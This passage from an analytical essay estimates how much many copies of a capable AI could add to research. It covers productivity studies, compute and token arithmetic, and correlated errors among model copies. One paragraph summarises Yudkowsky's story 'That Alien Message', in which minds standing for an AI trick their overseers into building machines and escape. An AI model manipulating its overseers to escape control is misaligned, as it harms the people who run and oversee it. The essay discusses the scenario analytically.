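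Yudkowsky also argues that society is a weaker competitor than its population suggests. Seven billion brains might perform about 10²⁶ operations per second, by a crude count of neurons and synapses. But most people aren't scientists, and those who are need years of schooling, sleep every night and spend much of their time explaining things to each other. Few of them work on any particular problem. After allowing for this, he suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to such a problem.

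He doesn't put a number on most of these losses, so his conclusion is closer to a hunch than an estimate. He also counts people who grow food and build telescopes as idle, although scientists depend on them. He acknowledges a related worry, that an AI might have to spend most of its effort supporting itself. The argument is strongest for fields with few researchers and little need for equipment, where the society an AI has to out-invent may be only a few hundred people.

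The most vivid version of his case is a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a binary code. After a month and a half they have transmitted about four million bits, which form a single picture. Another picture arrives every ten years. Physicists work out from the first few that they show a universe with extra dimensions, and by the fifth they can predict nearly everything in the next one. The senders are slow and rather dim aliens who run the humans' world as a simulation. The humans get access to the aliens' internet and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that form tiny machines. The escape takes three alien days, or half a billion human years.

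The humans in the story represent an AI, and the aliens represent us. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in what he saw. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple.

But the humans in the story are a civilisation of very clever people with an enormous speed advantage, so *N*, *s* and *q* are all huge. The story therefore illustrates a fast version of the group claim, not the lone-agent claim.

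A commenter on Arthur Frost's adaptation of the story for animation (2024) objects that the humans have a whole universe to compute and experiment in, whereas an AI has only the computers that people give it. The same commenter thinks no one could infer how five-dimensional creatures reproduce from a video of them touching a rock, because too many biologies would fit. Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on the animation, agrees that the analogy is poor but finds it a semi-reasonable way to get a feeling for AI that is very superhuman, which is a much stronger assumption than "somewhat" superhuman.

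A reader of *That Alien Message* suggests a way to quantify the advantage of drawing better conclusions from the same data. Suppose each observation lets one thinker rule out half of the remaining hypotheses and another only a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the better thinker needs about 30 observations and the other about 72. The ratio of 2.4 stays the same however many hypotheses there are. In this simple case, the weaker thinker can make up for lower ability with more data. The difference in ability then matters a great deal if each observation requires an expensive experiment, and very little if data are plentiful. But more data can't make up for lower ability if the weaker thinker never comes up with the right hypothesis.

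### What exceptional scientists add

Human scientists provide the only direct evidence of how much research output varies with ability. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, Alfred Lotka (1926) counted the papers of 6,891 chemists in an index covering ten years. Nearly 58 percent had published only one. The number of chemists with *n* papers fell roughly as 1/*n*², so for every hundred with one paper there was about one with ten. If this rule continued indefinitely, the output of the most productive person in a group would grow in proportion to the group's size, whereas under a normal curve it would grow far more slowly.

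William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, suggested in 1957 why moderate differences in ability could produce such large differences in output. Publishing a paper requires several abilities, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and persisting until the paper is in print. If a person's output is proportional to the product of eight such factors, someone 50 percent better than a colleague at each will publish about 25 times as many papers.

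Shockley's rule makes a "somewhat" better mind look more formidable than Grace's argument implies. Under the rule, a mind would need to be only 4.3 times as good as an average worker in each of eight factors to equal 125,310 of them, the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project. But Shockley was explaining how many papers people write, and nobody has shown that his rule applies to building uranium plants. Part of the skew in publications also comes from famous scientists getting more money, better students and authorship on other people's papers.

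Testing people before they start their careers avoids some of that problem. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed several thousand participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils with a maximum score of 42. Each additional point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics publications and 4.5 percent more citations later. Over 20 points, that compounds to about 1.7 times the publications and 2.4 times the citations. So even among exceptional teenagers, those who scored higher went on to contribute more. But participants from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer publications than equally high scorers from rich countries, so a good part of what a talented person achieves depends on where they work.

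*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. It compared their co-authors with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. After a scientist died, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and didn't recover.

That seems to show that stars are hard to replace, but a later study of the same kind suggests that some stars also discourage other people from entering their fields. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 stars who had died. Former collaborators published less in those fields after the deaths, but outsiders published about 8 percent more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. A star therefore adds less to a field than the star produces, because some of that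 work displaces work that others would have done.

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities on university departments. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. When a department lost 10 percent of its scientific talent, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower for decades. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. The loss of stars did particular damage because they had attracted other good scientists. The loss to the world was presumably smaller than the loss to these departments, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in Britain or the United States.

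The best evidence that individuals are replaceable is that several people often make the same discovery independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases, including calculus and natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264, of which 179 involved two discoverers and the rest three or more. In such cases, the first discoverer may have brought the discovery forward by a few years or less. However, these lists can't show how common duplication is, because they leave out every discovery that only one person made. They also don't show that ability is unimportant. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, who both invented calculus, were exceptional mathematicians.

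Duplicate inventions are about as common as the normal curve predicts. In a population of a million, the best person is on average only about a fifth of a standard deviation, or three IQ points, ahead of the runner-up, so somebody else could solve almost any problem that the best person can. If an AI two standard deviations beyond everyone solved a problem, no human would be about to solve it too, although a rival company's AI might be.

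These studies all compare people with other people, so they don't measure what ability beyond the human range would add. An olympiad score can't go above 42, and nobody knows what would correspond to a 60. The effect of each extra point might stay the same, shrink because the remaining obstacles have nothing to do with ability, or jump because a new kind of problem becomes solvable. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann, his favourite example of human genius, was far more than twice as productive as an average person without having even twice the brain. This shows that large differences in output don't require large differences in brain size, but it doesn't show what a mind better than von Neumann's could do.

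### Headroom

Greater ability is useful only if a task has *headroom*, which is how far it is possible to improve on the best human performance. Noughts and crosses has none because many children already play it perfectly, and predicting a fair lottery has none because ability doesn't help. Chess had a lot. Yudkowsky points out that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was far stronger than Kasparov while running at 2.8 billion operations per second, several million times fewer than Yudkowsky's rough figure for a human brain.

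Yudkowsky thinks science also has room to improve. People do science with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows and outwitting each other, and most of them can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He also sees no reason why improving a mind should suddenly become much harder just above the human level. This is a good argument that better thinking is possible, but it's less clear that better thinking would lead to much better technology, because the laws of physics may leave little to find, as with Vinding's engines. Yudkowsky admits that human-level abstraction seems sufficient for every future technology we can imagine. He rightly doesn't consider this strong evidence, since we could hardly imagine technologies that required more.

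A large improvement at one step of a project may do little for the project as a whole. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if pure thought could predict the structure of proteins, molecular nanotechnology (machines built to atomic precision) was liable to follow very soon. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the structures of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods. Six years later, there is still no such nanotechnology. This is an imperfect test, because AlphaFold 2 does only one thing and Yudkowsky had a general superintelligence in mind, but it suggests that predicting protein structure wasn't the only difficult step.

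In the additive model, headroom limits how many people one agent can be worth. Several of Shockley's eight factors, for example, have an obvious ceiling. A researcher who already finishes and submits every worthwhile paper can't become four times better at submitting. If only three of the factors had any headroom, an agent would have to be 50 times as good as an average worker in each of the three to equal the Manhattan Project's workforce, instead of 4.3 times as good in all eight.

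In the best-of-N model, a ceiling on useful ability reduces a superhuman mind's advantage over a large population. If ability at some task stops helping beyond 5 standard deviations above average, even an unlimited mind would barely improve on the best attempt from a million people, because the best of them is at nearly 4.9. If the ceiling is at 20, no human population comes close to it.

In the threshold model, being slightly more able than the best human can be enough. Suppose a problem requires an ability of 6.5. There is only about a 4 percent chance that anyone among a billion people can solve it, while agents at 7 and 20 both can. The agent at 20 may also solve problems that the agent at 7 can't, but its extra ability doesn't help with this one. If the solution then needs a million hours of routine engineering, the agent at 7 still has to find somebody to do that work.

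## How many copies of an AI can run, and how fast

A million hours of routine engineering would keep 500 people busy for a year. A company with a suitable AI model could give the work to copies of the model instead, and each extra copy costs only what it takes to run. The number of copies the company can run depends mainly on its chips.

### From training to running

AI models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. A model's *parameters* are the numbers in its file, and its *active* parameters are the ones it uses for a given token, often a small part of the file. For each token, the chips do about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition.

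Training on a token takes about six operations per active parameter, only about three times as many as writing one, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. Training takes a lot of computation because there is so much text. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. One agent writing 40 tokens a second would need about 24,000 years to write that much. If the same chips then ran the model as efficiently as they trained it, they could write 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, enough for about 260,000 agents writing at that speed. The model's size doesn't change this number, because a larger model takes proportionally more computation both to train and to run.

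For a given cluster of chips, the calculation is:

**agents = (chips × operations per second × utilisation) / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per agent)**

The top line is the number of operations the cluster delivers each second, and the bottom line is the number that one agent needs. *Utilisation* is the fraction of the chips' maximum speed that goes into useful work.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023), would deliver 10¹⁹ operations a second at 10 percent utilisation. An agent with 10¹¹ active parameters that writes 40 tokens a second needs 8 × 10¹² operations a second, so the cluster could run about 1.25 million agents at once.

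Each assumption changes the answer proportionally, so if the model had ten times as many active parameters, the same chips could run only 125,000 agents. Leading developers rarely publish active parameter counts. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, has between 50 and 300 billion, which would mean from 2.5 million agents down to about 420,000 on the same chips.

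### Memory, context and waiting

Utilisation is harder to estimate than the other terms. To generate each token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about everything in the agent's context. Fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. Serving many agents together raises utilisation, because they can all share one reading of the parameters. But each agent's stored data must be fetched separately, and it grows with the length of the context.

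Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) has the most careful public calculation of this effect. It estimates the output if all of the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with 32 billion active parameters. Epoch AI calculated the theoretical output, then corrected it using 111 test runs. The last two columns below apply the formula to Epoch AI's results.

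| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all chips | Implied utilisation | Agents at 40 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 3% | 500 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 0.9% | 150 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 0.08% | 12.5 million |

Agents that read a lot for every line they write, as research agents often do, therefore cost up to forty times as much to run. The 10 percent in the worked example looks optimistic, although two things make the table too pessimistic for that cluster. The example's slower chips are easier to keep busy. Epoch AI also assumes that every request starts from scratch, whereas a company can often keep an agent's stored data from one step to the next. Even so, a cluster that can run 1.25 million agents with short contexts could easily be limited to tens of thousands with long ones.

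Agents also spend time waiting for tools, such as a program that takes ten minutes to run. A waiting agent uses no operations. If every agent waits half the time, the cluster can therefore host 2.5 million agents instead of 1.25 million, but they will write the same amount in total.

### Estimates of the number of copies

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early estimate in 2022. He assumed that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ operations to train and need 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The operations used for training would then be enough to run the model for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. He concluded that whoever trained the model could run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal in number to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

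The division is right, but it is based on an enormous training run of 10³⁰ operations. All the chips in Epoch AI's calculation would need about nine months at their full advertised speed to do that many. His figure describes what a very large cluster might do in the 2030s, and is little guide to what today's clusters can do.

Amodei says that his millions of instances, each running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, match the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Reaching both that number of instances and that speed is harder than reaching either alone. If people think at about 8 tokens a second, a rough figure discussed below, a million instances would need about 170,000 of the worked example's chips to run at 10 times human speed, and about 1.7 million to run at 100 times. Newer chips reduce both numbers, but a "country of geniuses" at the high end of both instance count and speed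 would still need far more chips than one at the low end.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how fast AI research effort could grow. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Multiplying the two gives an AI "population" that grows 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. If AI research effort ever equalled that of all human researchers and both trends continued, it would be 25 times as large a year later.

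More recent figures support the first of these factors. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold.

The tenfold factor is more doubtful. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it largely on prices: a model better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, cost about $0.04 per million tokens in early 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 had cost $20 in late 2022. This very large fall was in the price of an ability that was no longer impressive. If a developer always runs its newest and largest model, its number of agents will grow much more slowly, but the agents will be better. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is usually the better use of the resources. Their 25-fold growth is therefore more a claim about *N* times *q* than about the number of agents.

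### How many tokens make a working day?

Converting these figures into a number of human researchers requires an assumption about how many tokens a person's work is worth. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, shows how difficult this is.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token total in two ways. The first starts from an estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. Dividing by the number of operations GPT-5 likely needs per token gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second starts from the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT was sending each day. If each took 4,000 tokens and other customers added a quarter, the total would be 20 trillion. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion, which is what 5.5 million agents would write working nonstop.

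Up to this point the two routes agree fairly well. Epoch AI then converted the tokens into workers in two ways:

- People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. OpenAI's daily output would then match 80 million workers.
- In software tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A working day is then worth 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output matches 2.4 to 24 million workers.

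Combining these gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They counted as workers only for tasks that AI could already do, and Epoch AI cautioned that they could not replace 7 million employees.

Epoch AI also mentions an older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. Assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, OpenAI would have had about 100,000 AI workers. Epoch AI says this is 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is actually 70 times smaller.

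The first conversion assumes that a token from a model is worth as much as a token of human thought. There is no particular reason to believe this. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take. The METR conversion is based on finished work, but only one kind of work and one model. It is probably the better guide to software work and a poor guide to chemistry.

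The two conversions give very different populations for the worked example. The 1.25 million agents, running day and night, write about 4.3 trillion tokens a day. That corresponds to 18 million people by the thinking-speed conversion, and between 540,000 and 5.4 million by the METR conversion.

The same problem affects estimates of *s*, an agent's speed. People think at the equivalent of about 8 tokens a second, so an agent that writes 40 tokens a second seems five times as fast. But if the agent uses 100,000 to a million tokens to do an hour of human work, it needs between 42 minutes and 7 hours, so it might be slightly faster than a person or much slower.

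### What speed adds that numbers do not

Suppose a project would take one person a million days, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes 1,000 of those days. A thousand people could finish it in 1,000 days at best, and a million people would still need 1,000 days. A thousand agents that each worked ten times as fast as a person could finish in 100 days.

In general, if *W* is the total work and *D* is the length of the longest chain, both in human working days, then *N* agents of speed *s* need at least

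**time = max(W / N, D) / s**

where max means the larger of the two. Adding agents helps until *W*/*N* falls to *D*, and after that only speed does. Mathematics has many long chains, since one lemma often depends on the last. Checking a million candidate drug molecules on a computer has hardly any.

A cluster can run fewer agents at a higher speed, up to a limit. AISafety.info points out that a computer could do a computation in a millionth of the time by applying a million times the computing power per second. In the formula for the number of agents, doubling each agent's tokens per second halves the number of agents. In practice the number falls by more than half, because the company has to serve fewer agents together to speed each one up, so fewer agents share each reading of the parameters and the chips are idle for longer.

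Each step also takes a minimum amount of time. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to the test runs, it found a delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, however many agents the chips were serving. That delay alone would limit an agent to 200 tokens a second. In a common technique, a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. This can triple the limit to about 600 tokens a second, or some 70 times the speed of human thought, measured in words. Better chips and software could raise the limit further.

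Companies currently run their largest models for customers much more slowly than that. In spot checks in 2026, Epoch AI measured about 30 to 35 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is partly a commercial choice, because slower service lets the same chips serve more customers. A research project with one very long chain of steps might choose faster service.

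### When an AI project reaches the size of a society

UNESCO estimated in its 2021 *Science Report* that the world had about 8.9 million researchers in 2018, counting part-time work as fractions of a person. If that number grew by 3 to 4 percent a year, it would reach 11 or 12 million by 2026.

Ten million agents would need about 800,000 of the chips in the worked example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in 2025, though it used more than half of them for training and experiments and most of the rest for customers. So if one agent counts as one researcher, a leading company has roughly enough chips to run as many agents as the world has researchers when contexts are short, but far too few when contexts are long.

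Companies use far fewer copies for research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, a figure the company disclosed in September. Under the assumptions of the worked example, they would occupy only 2,400 chips. OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for a total of 5.7 working days per calendar day in the autumn, eleven times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026). At eight hours per working day, that is about two agents per researcher running around the clock.

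Anthropic would need 300 to 400 times as many agents to match the number of researchers in the world. That would take less than two years at MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth rate of 25-fold a year, and nearly four years at the 4.6-fold a year that Epoch AI measured. But the date on which a company passes ten million agents may not mean much, because the company can increase the number much faster by taking chips away from customers, and it can add useless agents as easily as useful ones.

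The threshold is far lower for a single field. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people are behind recent progress in AI. It argues that a similar number of human-level AI workers should speed up that progress substantially. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are already in this range in number, though they are not human-level at everything.

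METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate has a wide range, about 1.3 to 3 times according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and METR attributes most, but not all, of the speed-up to AI's own work on research. A doubling is a large effect for a whole company, but it is much less than one would expect if each agent were another good researcher and progress rose in proportion to their number.

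Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. He doesn't infer an eightfold increase because writing code is only part of the job. Some of his colleagues disagree even with the lower figure.

When staff work faster, AI progress speeds up by less, partly because experiments still need chips and partly because extra research effort has diminishing returns. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic's estimate of the required speed-up was far higher.

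The agents' success rate also varies widely by task. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they succeeded on their own in 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run, but in only 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that run its models. If four agents each had an independent 25 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed in 68 percent of cases. But if all four are copies that fail for the same reason, the chance stays at 25 percent.

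## What independent copies add when they do not communicate

The simplest way to use many copies of a model is to give them all the same problem and let each work alone. Somebody then picks an answer that passes a test, or takes the answer that most copies gave.

### The chance that at least one copy succeeds

Suppose each copy has a probability *p* of solving a problem, and no copy's result affects another's. One copy fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* copies fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

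**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If each copy's chance of solving a problem, *p*, is 5 percent, the chance that at least one copy solves it is 40 percent with ten copies, 92 percent with fifty and 99.4 percent with a hundred. When *p* is small, about 3/*p* copies give a 95 percent chance. A company able to run three million copies could therefore expect to solve a problem that a single copy solves once in a million attempts.

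The formula is too optimistic if *p* is an average over problems of different difficulty. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts might have a 10 percent chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Fifty copies would then solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50 percent of the total, instead of the 92 percent the formula gives. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula always overestimates when difficulty varies.

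They also show that if some problems are very hard but not impossible, the unsolved share can fall only as a power of the number of attempts. With an exponent of 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many copies, and with an exponent of 0.3 it takes about ten times as many. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that Brown and colleagues observed roughly this pattern in mathematics, code and formal proofs in 2024.

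More training doesn't necessarily help a group of AI copies that relies on having many members. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding answers that a checker accepts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that this can raise a model's success rate on one attempt while lowering its success rate over 256 attempts. The model gets more reliable on problems it could often solve already, but loses the ability to solve some that it used to solve occasionally.

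### Recognising the right answer

One correct answer among ten thousand is useful only if somebody can identify it. For some work this is easy. A proof-checking program can confirm every step of a formal mathematical proof, and programmers can run new code against a set of tests. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that without such evidence, more attempts raise the chance that a good answer appears but don't make it easier to identify.

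When correct answers are rare, most of the answers that pass even a fairly good test may be wrong. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is correct, and the test passes every correct answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. On average, 10,000 attempts will then produce one correct answer and about ten wrong ones that pass. Running more copies increases both numbers but leaves the ratio unchanged.

If there is no test for the right answer, the usual fallback is a vote. As the number of copies grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time. One copy has a 30 percent chance of being right, but a vote of ten thousand copies is almost certain to be wrong. If the wrong answers were all different, the right answer would win with the same 30 percent.

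Bay and Yearick measured how much this matters by reanalysing records of repeated attempts at mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the small open model Llama-3-8B found the right answer to essentially every problem at least once in 10,000 attempts, but the vote was right on only 87 percent. On harder problems, a smaller model found the right answer to 88 percent within 256 attempts, but the vote was right on only 45 percent. The vote had stopped improving by about the 64th attempt.

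A trained checking model doesn't necessarily pick a correct answer when one is present. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 attempts to 16 raised the chance that a correct answer was present from 60 to 69 percent, but the accuracy of the answer the system picked stayed at about 38 percent.

Leading models would do far better on these problems. But a research project needs extra copies mainly for problems its model usually gets wrong, and on those, a vote among the copies may just make the usual mistake more likely.

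### Why copies fail together

Copies of a model are independent in one sense, even though they run from the same file. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of 256 attempts at each problem and found that a model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed from one session to the next. Apart from luck, one copy's failure on that problem had no connection with another's.

But every copy has the same *p* for the same problem, so if the model lacks an idea that a proof requires, *p* may be zero for all of them. The fifty copies above each had a 10 percent chance on the same half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Suppose fifty people also each had a 10 percent chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, but each person's half was chosen at random. The average success rate would still be 5 percent, but together the people would solve 92 percent of the problems,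 compared with 50 percent for the copies.

Different models also make similar mistakes, which limits the benefit of switching to a rival's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random errors. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, since two models that gave the same correct answer would both be marked wrong.

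*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of fifteen models was right. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

### How many votes a crowd of copies is worth

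Statisticians have a formula for this kind of redundancy, which they first used for surveys that question several members of one household. Score each copy 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and call the variance of a single score *v*. The average of *N* independent scores has a variance of *v*/*N*. If every pair of copies has a correlation of *r*, each pair adds some shared error, and the variance becomes *v*(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. That is the variance one would get from a smaller number of independent copies, namely

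**effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)**

| Correlation | 10 copies | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | Limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between copies is only 0.1, ten thousand copies count for about ten independent ones. In the attempts that Bay and Yearick reanalysed, the correlation across a whole set of problems was between 0.4 and 0.6, so any number of attempts would count for at most about two independent ones.

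The formula is exact for averages and approximate for votes. It doesn't apply to a search with a reliable test, where one success is enough. Ten thousand copies looking for a proof can be far more likely to find one than ten copies, if *p* isn't zero.

### The Ringelmann law

The formula treats the correlation as fixed, but in practice it might change with the size of the group. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, allow for this. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI model that chatbots run on, and Maximilien Ringelmann was a French engineer whose measurements of rope-pulling, published in 1913, showed that each person contributes less as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that the correlation is *c*/*N*ᵝ, which gives

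**effective number = N / (1 + c(N − 1)/Nᵝ)**

Here *c* measures how alike the agents' answers are to begin with, and *β* measures how quickly that likeness fades as the group grows. If *β* is zero, the effective number can never exceed 1/*c*. If *β* is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but more slowly than the group. When *β* is 0.25, for example, doubling the effective number takes about sixteen times as many agents. The effective number grows in proportion to the group only if *β* is 1 or more.

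The paper's main experiments used groups of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They measured each group's effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all *N* copies give the same answer and *N* if every copy gives a different one. The last column below applies the paper's fitted values to copies that never saw each other's work.

| Questions | c | β | Effective number, 30 copies |
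|---|---|---|---|
| University subjects, multiple choice | 0.93 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 0.86 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Word problems with a numerical answer | 0.43 | 0.25 | 4.7 |

On the multiple-choice questions, thirty copies gave barely more variety than one. The measured ceilings are far below four, the most different answers a question with four options can have. A single copy got only 56 percent of the university questions right, so the copies weren't all agreeing because the questions were easy, and they must often have agreed on the same wrong answer.

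On the word problems, voting was no more accurate with 30 copies than with two. The variety count looks more promising for these problems than for the others, and ten thousand copies would count for 23 if the law held far beyond the 30 copies tested. But the count grows because copies that get a calculation wrong produce many different wrong numbers, and every new number counts as variety.

Another reason to expect a hard limit is that copies that don't communicate can't be affected by how many others are running. Any two are therefore as likely to agree in a group of three million as in a group of three, so their correlation is constant, and *β* is zero if one measures agreement directly. On the word problems, the agreement between pairs was about 0.5, which implies a limit of two.

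Better models may gain even less from additional copies. Bertalanič and Fortuna also had each copy revise its own answer without seeing the others. On the word problems, the effective number for 30 copies after revision was 6.1 with the small model and 3.8 with a version about four times the size. Part of the drop is harmless, because better models agree on more correct answers. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also share more of their errors.

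When fitted to groups of five or fewer agents, the law predicted the results of groups of up to 30 with average errors of 5 to 12 percent. But the tasks were short questions with one right answer, and the agents had no tools. Nobody has shown that the same values of *c* hold for agents that spend a week on a research problem, where two copies could take different paths at many more points.

### Mixing prompts and models

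If similarity is the problem, a company could make its agents differ. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested two ways to do this: giving agents different personas, such as "expert mathematician" or "careful logician", and running them on different models.

They measure variety with a number called K*. Software converts each agent's full written reasoning into a list of numbers that represents a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings get similar directions. K* is the effective number of independent directions among the agents. It ranges from 1, if all the directions are the same, to the number of agents, if the directions have nothing in common. Two agents with a similarity of 0.9, on a scale where 1 means identical, have a K* of about 1.2. Calculating K* doesn't require the correct answers, so a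 company could use it on problems that nobody has solved.

The tests covered seven sets of questions and three small open models. When agents voted, sixteen identical agents were right 65.3 percent of the time on average. Eight agents with different personas did equally well. Four agents using different models reached 67.3 percent, and two agents that differed in both persona and model reached 67.7 percent. Accuracy stopped improving at about four agents when they were identical and about eight when they were mixed.

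Mixing models roughly doubled the useful size of a group, which still leaves it very far from the size of a society. The comparison also slightly overstates the benefit of mixing, because the score for identical agents is an average over the three models. A company that already ran only the best model would gain less, and in the test on Colombian law it would have lost accuracy by adding the others.

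K* is an imperfect guide to useful variety. On a set of school science questions, giving agents personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 but improved voting accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Using different models raised K* only to 1.25 but improved accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas may mostly change how an agent writes, while a different model sometimes has information that the others lack.

### Copies compared with people

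Correlated errors also limit how much a crowd of people can add. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. He cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Under the formula for the effective number, a crowd of such models, however large, would be equivalent to at most 1.3 independent forecasters, compared with at most three to ten for a crowd of people.

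The real difference may be smaller. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event pushes all the errors in the same direction. The human figures come from other studies, which may have measured something different. Also, the models he tested were from 2024 and 2025.

People have a larger advantage in searching for new ideas, because different people can find different ideas. Two chemists have different goals, and they have had different teachers, read different papers and seen different experiments fail. A scientist who wants credit also has a reason to avoid an approach that ten rivals are already trying, whereas copies with the same instructions have no such reason and will tend to start with the same approach.

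A company could give its copies some of these differences. Changing the instructions costs almost nothing, and telling each copy to try a different approach should work better than giving it a persona, if somebody can list the approaches. Copies could also read different papers or data, which can raise *p* above zero for the one copy that has the missing fact. Training separate models would make them differ more, but each is expensive to train, and developers train them on much the same text.

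The closest equivalent to a human career would be for each copy to work on its own problems for months and keep its notes. The long contexts would require a lot of compute, and any copy that needed another's result would have to rediscover it.

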